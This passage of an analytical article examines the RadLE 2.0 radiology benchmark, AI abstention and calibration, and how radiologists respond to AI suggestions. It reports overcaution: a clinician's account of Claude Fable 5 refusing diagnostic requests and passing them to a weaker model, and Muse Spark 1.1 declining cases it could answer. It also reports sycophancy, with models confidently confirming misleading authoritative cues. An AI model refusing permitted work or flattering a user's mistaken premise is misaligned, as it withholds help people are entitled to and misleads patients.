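Model B scores highest, as it should. But model C, which abstains at random, ties with model A, which never abstains, because for each point of coverage C gives up, it gains a point for errors handed over. The model that hands over every case is harder to score, because it gives no answers whose reliability the lab could measure. If the lab gave it zero for reliability, it would come last with 33%, but if the lab reasoned that a model with no answers has made no errors, it would get 67%, almost as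 much as model B.

Multiplying the three parts instead of averaging them would give zero to the useless model, but also to model A, which diagnoses 120 cases correctly. In a weighted average, model A would overtake model B if coverage counted for more than about 53% and the other two parts shared the rest equally.

According to The Decoder, RadLE-H measures whether a model's uncertainty leads it to hand over the cases it should. It does not measure whether a radiologist then gets those cases right. The lab could estimate this from existing data, because the panel of radiologists took the same benchmark. Muse Spark 1.1's handovers would be much more useful if the radiologists did well on the cases it declined than if everyone found those cases hard.

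### Why Muse Spark 1.1 declines more often

Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate fell from 73% to 38% because it declines to answer more often, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. The article takes its main benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

Artificial Analysis normally calculates the rate only from questions that a model fails to answer correctly. If The Decoder's figures follow that definition, the earlier model gave a wrong answer to 73 of every 100 such questions and the new one to 38. A model can lower this rate without learning any new facts, by declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

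Meta's own explanation is less specific. The safety section of *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* says that the model strongly resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions) and other attacks, and presents lower hallucination rates as a consequence. But resistance to attacks does not explain why a model would decline an ordinary question that it cannot answer correctly. Meta may have rewarded abstention in training, or the change may be a side effect of making the model more cautious in general. The difference matters for a hospital because general caution would also make the model decline cases it could have diagnosed.

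The same habit may have helped Muse Spark 1.1 on RadLE-H. But a model that detects when it lacks a fact may still miss that it has misread a scan. Declining more often also reduces coverage, so the model probably did not win by caution alone.

The result already applies to an older version of the model, because Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). An update can change how often a model abstains as well as its knowledge, so a hospital that had set a threshold for version 1.1 would have to retest that threshold on the new version.

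### An honest model that is rarely right

A perfectly calibrated model can be useless for deciding which cases to hand to a human. If it gets 60 of 200 cases right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer, a 70% confidence threshold would send all 200 to a human and save the hospital no work.

Another model could have the same accuracy and equally good calibration but be much more useful because its confidence ratings discriminate between right and wrong answers. Suppose its confidence was 90% in 20 cases, of which it got 18 right, and about 23% in the other 180, of which it got 42 right. It would also have 60 correct diagnoses. With the same threshold, it would keep the 20 cases, make two errors and hand over the other 180. Coverage would be only 10%, but those 20 patients could have an answer without waiting for a radiologist.

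A model may be right to hand over every case, giving it zero coverage, if a hospital selects only scans that have already puzzled its staff. Low coverage on a test as difficult as RadLE v1 does not show that a model would also hand over the ordinary pneumonias and fractures that make up much of a radiologist's work.

### Errors that no threshold catches

A confidence threshold cannot stop errors that the model rates at its highest confidence. The highest rating in RadLE 2.0 is 4, so a hospital that accepted only diagnoses rated 4 would still receive every wrong diagnosis with that rating. A finer scale does not necessarily help. One model in the brain-scan experiment was equally confident in its false alarms and its correct detections, so raising the threshold would have removed both at about the same rate.

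These errors limit how safe a handover system can be. In the first table, two of the invented model's 40 most confident answers are wrong. If the model gives all 40 the same confidence score, the hospital can avoid those two errors only by handing all 40 cases to a human.

Errors also vary in how much harm they do. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* recorded the models' confidence, where it was available, alongside labels for high-risk and unsafe answers. Researchers can use such data to count the errors that are both dangerous and confident, which is a better measure of the remaining risk than the overall error rate. RadLE 2.0 has confidence ratings but, as far as the lab has disclosed, no labels for harm.

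A hospital can add rules that send certain scans to a radiologist regardless of the model's confidence, such as every child's scan or every scan on which the model reports a condition that would lead to surgery. It can also have a radiologist check a random sample of the model's answers. A random 12 of model B's 120 answers would include, on average, between two and three of its 24 errors. That is too few to protect patients directly, but over several months the checks would show whether the error rate was rising.

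### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

A model may also decline a case because its developer has restricted medical answers. In Tangent's blog post *A Plea to the Labs*, a hospital clinician reports such refusals by Claude Fable 5, the model that leads RadLE-C. Fable 5 would not answer a question about a difficult electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, or any other case in which the clinician asked for a diagnosis. The system passed these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which the clinician considers a weaker model. Fable 5 sometimes answered general questions from someone posing as a patient, but any sign that the user wanted a diagnosis triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

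This is one user's experience, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards since. But it is hard to reconcile with the July results, because every RadLE case calls for a diagnosis and the score of 758 listed for Fable 5 requires at least 76 correct ones. The lab may have used an interface without these safeguards, or its prompt may not have triggered them. Opus 4.8 may also have answered some of the cases, in which case part of the leading score would belong to a different model.

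The lab has not published whether RadLE 2.0 counted refusals as "I don't know", and the choice could change a score substantially. A model that answered with full confidence every time and was right 75% of the time would score 1,000 points on 200 cases. If a safeguard blocked 40 of those cases regardless of difficulty and the lab counted the refusals as abstentions, the model would score about 800, although it was no worse at reading scans. If the lab left out the blocked cases and scaled up the rest, the model would still score about 1,000. On RadLE-H, the refusals could count as successful handovers if the model would have got those cases wrong.

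Policy refusals resemble model C's random abstentions because they depend on the request, not on how hard the scan is. A safeguard that blocked 80 of model A's cases at random would stop 32 errors and 48 correct diagnoses. Rewording the request can help distinguish a policy refusal from one caused by uncertainty. A model that declines because it cannot read the scan should still decline when a patient asks instead of a doctor, while Tangent's experience suggests that a policy refusal may disappear. The lab could also record refusal messages separately from "I don't know" answers.

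Tangent objects that these safeguards replace a good answer with a worse one. The objection is strong when the case goes to a weaker model, because the user still gets an AI diagnosis and no doctor is involved. It is weaker in a hospital that sends every refusal to a radiologist, though the radiologist would then spend time on many cases that the model could have diagnosed. Tangent also argues that current models make fewer diagnostic mistakes than the average doctor. RadLE 2.0 does not support this claim for difficult scans, at least when models are compared with radiologists.

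### Choosing between accuracy and handover

Accuracy counts every correct diagnosis, including a lucky guess, while a handover index can give a model credit for declining a case it would probably get wrong, so Gemini 3 Pro can lead one ranking and Muse Spark 1.1 the other. Models A and B differ in the same way even though they read scans equally well.

A hospital's choice between the two models should depend on whether a radiologist checks the answers. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway and uses the model for suggestions, model A has an advantage because it suggests the right diagnosis in 120 cases, compared with 96 for model B. The radiologist can reject the wrong suggestions, as long as they do not sway the radiologist's judgement. If the answers go straight to the treating doctor, model B is much safer.

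When model B hands over its 80 uncertain cases to a radiologist who gets 75% of them right, the errors in that group fall from 56 to 20, or one error avoided for every 2.2 readings. Almost any hospital with a radiologist available would accept the extra readings for that reduction in errors. A clinic without a radiologist doesn't have this option, and may get more from model A if the staff treat its answers as tentative.

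### Deferral systems for X-rays and mammograms

Some hospitals already use a narrower form of handover. ChestLink, now part of the imaging company Sectra, reads chest X-rays and, without a radiologist, clears those it classifies as normal. According to HLTH (2026), a health-technology conference organizer, ChestLink clears 40% to 80% of cases at the sites that use it, involves a radiologist in uncertain cases, and has a "sensitivity for normal chest X-rays" of 99.9%.

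That phrase is ambiguous. Sensitivity usually means the share of abnormal cases that a test detects. If HLTH means this, ChestLink would wrongly clear about one in every 1,000 X-rays that show disease. If it means that the system recognizes 99.9% of normal X-rays, the figure doesn't measure how often the system misses disease. HLTH is also an industry source and does not describe the study behind the number. Coverage probably varies so widely because a site that screens healthy people has more normal X-rays to clear than a hospital ward does.

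ChestLink's coverage is not comparable with a RadLE model's, because ChestLink only has to decide whether an X-ray is normal and never has to name a rare disease. Every case in RadLE v1 had a diagnosis to find, so a system that clears only normal scans should have handed all 50 to a human. Much of ChestLink's coverage must come from the simplicity of its task, since the best method Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried on more varied questions could accept only 38% of answers.

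Google researchers tested CoDoC, a system that also takes the clinician's accuracy into account (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*). CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the AI model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. It then works out the scores at which the AI model is more reliable and those at which the clinician is. This is close to comparing *p* with *h*. The hospital does not have to retrain the AI model to use CoDoC.

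In a simulation on past mammograms from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%, compared with the standard British procedure. In that procedure, two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. The results show that a handover rule based on records of where each reader goes wrong can reduce both work and errors. However, the simulation does not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the mammograms that the system passed to them. Breast screening also involves one disease and thousands of past cases to learn from. A hospital would struggle to collect such records for the rare conditions in a test like RadLE, because it may see each one only a few times a year.

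## What the result shows about clinical use

The CRASH Lab's case against unsupervised use combines three claims. AI models make many errors on hard scans, their stated confidence does not show which answers are wrong, and the people who receive those answers often can't spot the errors. If all three hold, a patient should not depend on a reading that no radiologist has checked. RadLE 2.0 provides evidence on the first two claims, but it did not test how people use the models' answers, so the third depends on other experiments.

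The lab is responding to executives and investors who, in its view, overstate what AI can do. According to The Decoder, the team says claims that AI outdiagnoses 99% of doctors mostly rest on anecdotes or simulations. Two recent systems, MIRA and AMIE, raised expectations by keeping pace with general practitioners in simulated consultations. The team argues that an AI system must be able to recognize when it should not make a decision before anyone lets it decide alone.

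### Hard cases and ordinary work

The most obvious objection is spectrum bias, the distortion that arises when test cases are harder or easier than those seen in practice. Datta and colleagues deliberately introduced it into RadLE v1 to find the models' limits, and warned that the results might not apply to routine work.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 50 are hard, and a model gets 98% of the routine scans and 40% of the hard ones right. It makes 19 errors on the routine scans and 30 on the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is about 95%. The model would score 40% on a test made up only of hard cases, but a test made up only of routine cases would leave out the scans that account for 61% of its errors.

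Spectrum bias also affects how well calibrated a model's confidence appears. If the model stated 95% confidence on every scan, it would look almost perfectly calibrated across the hospital's patients, but it would be overconfident by 55 percentage points on the hard scans from patients with unusual diseases.

General-purpose models also have trouble with some routine work. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* compared three of them with two radiologists at finding tubes and catheters on 377 chest X-rays and judging their position. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of devices detected and the share of device-free images recognised as such. Random guessing would score 0.50.

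| Device | Best model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Feeding tube through the nose | 0.69 | at least 0.95 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter, which measures pressures in the heart | 0.53 | at least 0.92 |

The models' weakness therefore extends beyond rare diseases. Other AI systems do better on ordinary X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study in which seven thoracic radiologists rated chest X-ray reports. The study found no evidence that the AI-generated reports were less acceptable than the others. Acceptability is a looser standard than a correct diagnosis, but the result is a reason not to apply RadLE scores to every AI system and kind of scan.

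### Images without a history

A radiologist at work usually knows why a doctor ordered the scan and can check whether a spot was there last year. The human readers in RadLE v1 had neither kind of information, but the comparison was still fair because the models didn't have it either. The scores do not predict how well either group would do with the full record.

A clinical history can also mislead a model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* added misleading cues to cases involving the mouth and jaw. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the cue appeared to come from an authority. With authoritative cues, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If a patient writes "my doctor thinks this is a cyst" and the doctor is wrong, a model could therefore confidently confirm the mistake.

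### Limits of the first version and the second

Datta and colleagues set out the limits of RadLE v1 in their paper, but not all of them necessarily apply to RadLE 2.0.

| Possible limit | RadLE v1 | RadLE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 50 | 200 |
| Choice of cases | Deliberately hard | Selection rules unpublished |
| Information given to readers | One image, no history | Unpublished |
| Human panel | Four radiologists and four trainees | Size unpublished |
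| Outside access to the cases | None | Unpublished |
| Models | Versions from August 2025 | Versions from July 2026 or earlier, some since replaced |

Only the last of these limits is known to apply to the second version. Meta, for example, has since replaced the model that led the handover index. The second version uses more cases, which reduces one weakness of the first. Whether the other limits apply depends on details the lab has not yet published.

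The small size of the human panel mattered little in RadLE v1, where the radiologists led the best model by 53 points. In RadLE 2.0, the radiologists were nearly level with Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy, so a different group might have finished behind the model. The finding that models are overconfident does not depend on the panel, because it is based on each model's confidence and the accuracy of its own answers.

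Keeping the cases private is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot check the reference diagnoses or the marking. The contradictions in the first version's tables are a reason to want such a check. The lab keeps the cases private to stop models from training on them. For RadLE v1, it offered to let other groups run their own models and send in the answers for the lab's radiologists to mark. This allows outsiders to test a model but not to check the marking. Independent radiologists could do that under a confidentiality agreement without making the images public.

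Models also change faster than studies come out. Gemini 3 Pro overtook every earlier model on RadLE v1 within three months, though Datta and colleagues still judged it not ready for deployment. The lab plans to add new models to RadLE 2.0, which will help keep the ranking current.

Higher accuracy may not make the remaining errors easier to recognise. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises evidence that larger models, longer inputs and more computation raise average accuracy but also increase the risk of high-confidence errors that contradict the evidence. If that holds for image reading, the warning about confidence will still apply after the July accuracy scores are out of date.

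### Can doctors catch a wrong suggestion?

The chest-image experiment described earlier also tested how doctors respond to AI advice. AuntMinnie reports that a team led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 cases with suggestions from one of two models. GPT-5, the more accurate model, worked from radiologists' written descriptions, while the older and less accurate GPT-4o worked from the images.

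The researchers reported their findings as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the outcome becomes more likely as the factor increases, and a ratio below 1 means it becomes less likely.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Reader responds appropriately to the suggestion | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader responds appropriately to the suggestion | 2.06 |
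| Better explanation | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better explanation | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

If readers initially accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to 42%, and a ratio of 0.54 would lower it to 19%. Good explanations therefore make readers more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers initially missed a fungal infection, but all five identified it after seeing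 the model's suggestion.

The association between model confidence and good decisions seems to conflict with RadLE 2.0, where high confidence was a poor guide. The set-up may explain the difference. GPT-5 had expert descriptions and was right almost three times as often as GPT-4o. If it was also more confident, readers could have done better with confident suggestions simply because most of them came from GPT-5. The effect of confidence was weaker among experts.

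*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether the format of the advice matters. In it, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats led to no statistically significant improvement.

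The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when the model was wrong. For the list, agreement means agreement with the first item.

| Format of the advice | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. These figures give that conclusion little support, since radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, though some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers controlled for whether the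 model was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced radiologists too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These drops are very large, but the exact figures are a poor guide to hospital practice because the experiment used a simulated product and built trust in it first.

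Trainees showed a similar pattern in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents. The odds of following a wrong AI estimate were about 90% lower for advanced residents than for those early in their training.

These results support the lab's claim that users miss errors, but they weaken the case for its remedy. If a confident wrong suggestion can sway an experienced radiologist, a doctor's signature does not guarantee an independent check. Hospitals could reduce the problem by having radiologists record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Regular use of AI might also erode the skill that supervision requires. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they detected precancerous lesions at a rate of 22.4%, down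 from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Patients usually have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the chatbot's. In discussing people who upload X-rays and MRI scans, The Decoder cites a study in *npj Digital Medicine* which found that widely used chatbots frequently give unreliable answers to medical questions. The finding as reported concerns medical questions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about scans.

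Tangent, the hospital clinician who criticised Claude Fable 5's refusals, objects that studies of this kind test outdated models. One widely reported study of dangerous advice tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to Tangent, those models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and failed mainly when users prompted them badly. The complaint about old models is fair, but the one about prompting is less convincing, because patients write the prompts and cannot be expected to know which details a doctor would include.

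A model could make up for a poor prompt by asking questions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework for getting models to ask for context and express doubt. With BODHI, one model went from asking an appropriate clarifying question less than 8% of the time to 97%, and another went from zero to about 74%. Maximin Lange, one of its developers, argues that the system should make its uncertainty visible so that doctors don't have to second-guess every answer. His team has tested BODHI only on written cases. Asking about symptoms would help a patient who left them out, but it would not reveal a finding the model had missed in the scan.

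### The study of 21 models

The Decoder also cites a study of 21 models as evidence that AI is not ready for unsupervised clinical use. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took each model step by step through 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At each step, the model answered questions that had several correct options. These covered the differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the symptoms), the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

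The models did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the team works, says every model got it right more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. The failure rate on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an answer failed if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. The medical website Peter Attia MD reports accuracy of about 75% on the same questions, which is compatible with a failure rate above 80%. If a model judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right on only about 18% of questions (0.75⁶).

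Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone cannot establish this, because a list can fail by being too long as well as too short. Better lists might not solve the problem for users. In Spitzer's experiment, participants agreed with wrong diagnoses most often when they were given the list of five, although a list is supposed to help them consider alternatives.

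The study's summary score is also easy to mistake for an accuracy. It is based on the area of the shape formed by plotting accuracy in five domains of clinical work on a radar chart. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅ in the order plotted, the score is (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5. A model with 88% accuracy in every domain would therefore score only 0.77, so Grok 4's top score of 0.78 does not mean that it got 22% of the questions wrong. The models ranked almost exactly the same by this score as by ordinary accuracy.

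No doctors answered the questions, so the study does not show that the models were worse than doctors. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores. The published cases may have been in the training data, which would have raised scores. Several models did better on questions with images than on those without, but this does not contradict the poor image reading in RadLE v1, because the two sets contained different questions and the cases came with a written history.

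### The case for letting models diagnose

Tangent argues that refusing to let models diagnose is itself harmful. It cites estimates that preventable medical errors kill at least 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in the United States. Many of those errors are far more basic than the puzzles that now challenge AI models. Medicine already accepts that informed patients will sometimes make bad decisions. Tangent considers a clear disclaimer sufficient and the models' opinions worth considering despite their mistakes. It concedes that the models have not outperformed a whole hospital, where colleagues and further tests can correct a first impression.

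Several studies support this view for written cases. TechTarget reports that an advanced language model outperformed physicians on various clinical reasoning tasks, although the researchers cautioned that this did not make it ready to practise on its own. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, models scored higher than clinicians on most measures of response quality, with the largest differences in safety and accurate reasoning. The models' answers were much longer, which may have raised their scores for completeness.

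Researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 58 doctors to work through six written cases with or without a language model. Doctors averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning with the model and 42.6% without it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The model alone did better than the doctors who used it, except in about a third of cases. The gain of almost 29 points is a strong argument for giving clinics with few specialists access to a model.

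Models reason much better from written findings than from raw scans, so RadLE 2.0 does not refute these results. Tangent's example fits this pattern, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could consistently solve a difficult electrocardiogram only with the patient's history and software for zooming in on the image. The evidence supports letting models suggest diagnoses from findings that a doctor has checked, but it is much weaker for acting on a model's own reading of a difficult scan.

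The lab's argument also leaves out patients without access to a radiologist. For them, an unsupervised reading by a model might still be better than none. RadLE 2.0 cannot settle this because it compared the models with radiologists, not with a wait of several days or a general doctor reading the scan alone.

### Radiology models and hospital software

The medical models in RadLE 2.0 did poorly, but Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed a simulated UK specialist examination, which challenges the impression that medical training does little for a model. Two details limit the comparison. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues compared their model with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, none of which led a RadLE 2.0 index. Harrison.Rad 1.5 also reads X-rays and mammograms, whereas almost three quarters of the RadLE v1 cases were CT or MRI images.

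The passing score also came from an "Agent" version, which can consult the company's other models. On an older format of the same examination, the core model passed only 24.3% of full exam sheets, according to *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model That Can Draft Reports*. The scoring method can put general-purpose models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score, 31.9%, on one of the company's own tests, and the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* says this may be because its answers did not follow the expected format.

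Independent evaluations of the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, are more informative. Mall and colleagues cite a study in which it hallucinated less than the other models tested (5.7%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5). In a separate evaluation of 117 cases, reviewers rated its reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. Specialised training can evidently produce a better radiology model, but this one did not match the radiologists.

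Neither version has clearance for clinical use in any country. The Harrison.ai products that hospitals use are separate detection tools, which look for a predefined set of findings on chest X-rays and on CT scans of the head and chest. RadLE 2.0 did not test tools like these the way hospitals use them, so its results are little help in judging whether a detector for brain bleeds works. A regulator's approval of that detector is also no evidence that a chatbot can read the same scan.

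### What a regulator would need to know

In the RadLE v1 paper, Datta and colleagues called for regulators to require tests on highly complex cases as well as standard collections. They also wanted mandatory expert oversight and clear disclosure of a model's limits, particularly in products for patients, but none of these recommendations covers confidence.

RadLE 2.0 gives regulators a reason to require calibration reporting. Developers could report the share of correct answers at each confidence level, separately for routine and difficult scans. For the invented hospital model, combined figures would show 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, hiding its 40% accuracy on hard cases. Some developers may readily accept such a rule, since Mall and colleagues describe calibrated confidence estimates as desirable for clinical use.

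Figures for the model alone would still not be enough, because the way software presents an answer changes what doctors do with it. In Spitzer's experiment, the correct diagnosis appeared in 80% of the five-item lists and 80% of the step-by-step answers, but radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses more than twice as often when they saw the list. A regulator could detect that difference only by requiring a test with doctors.
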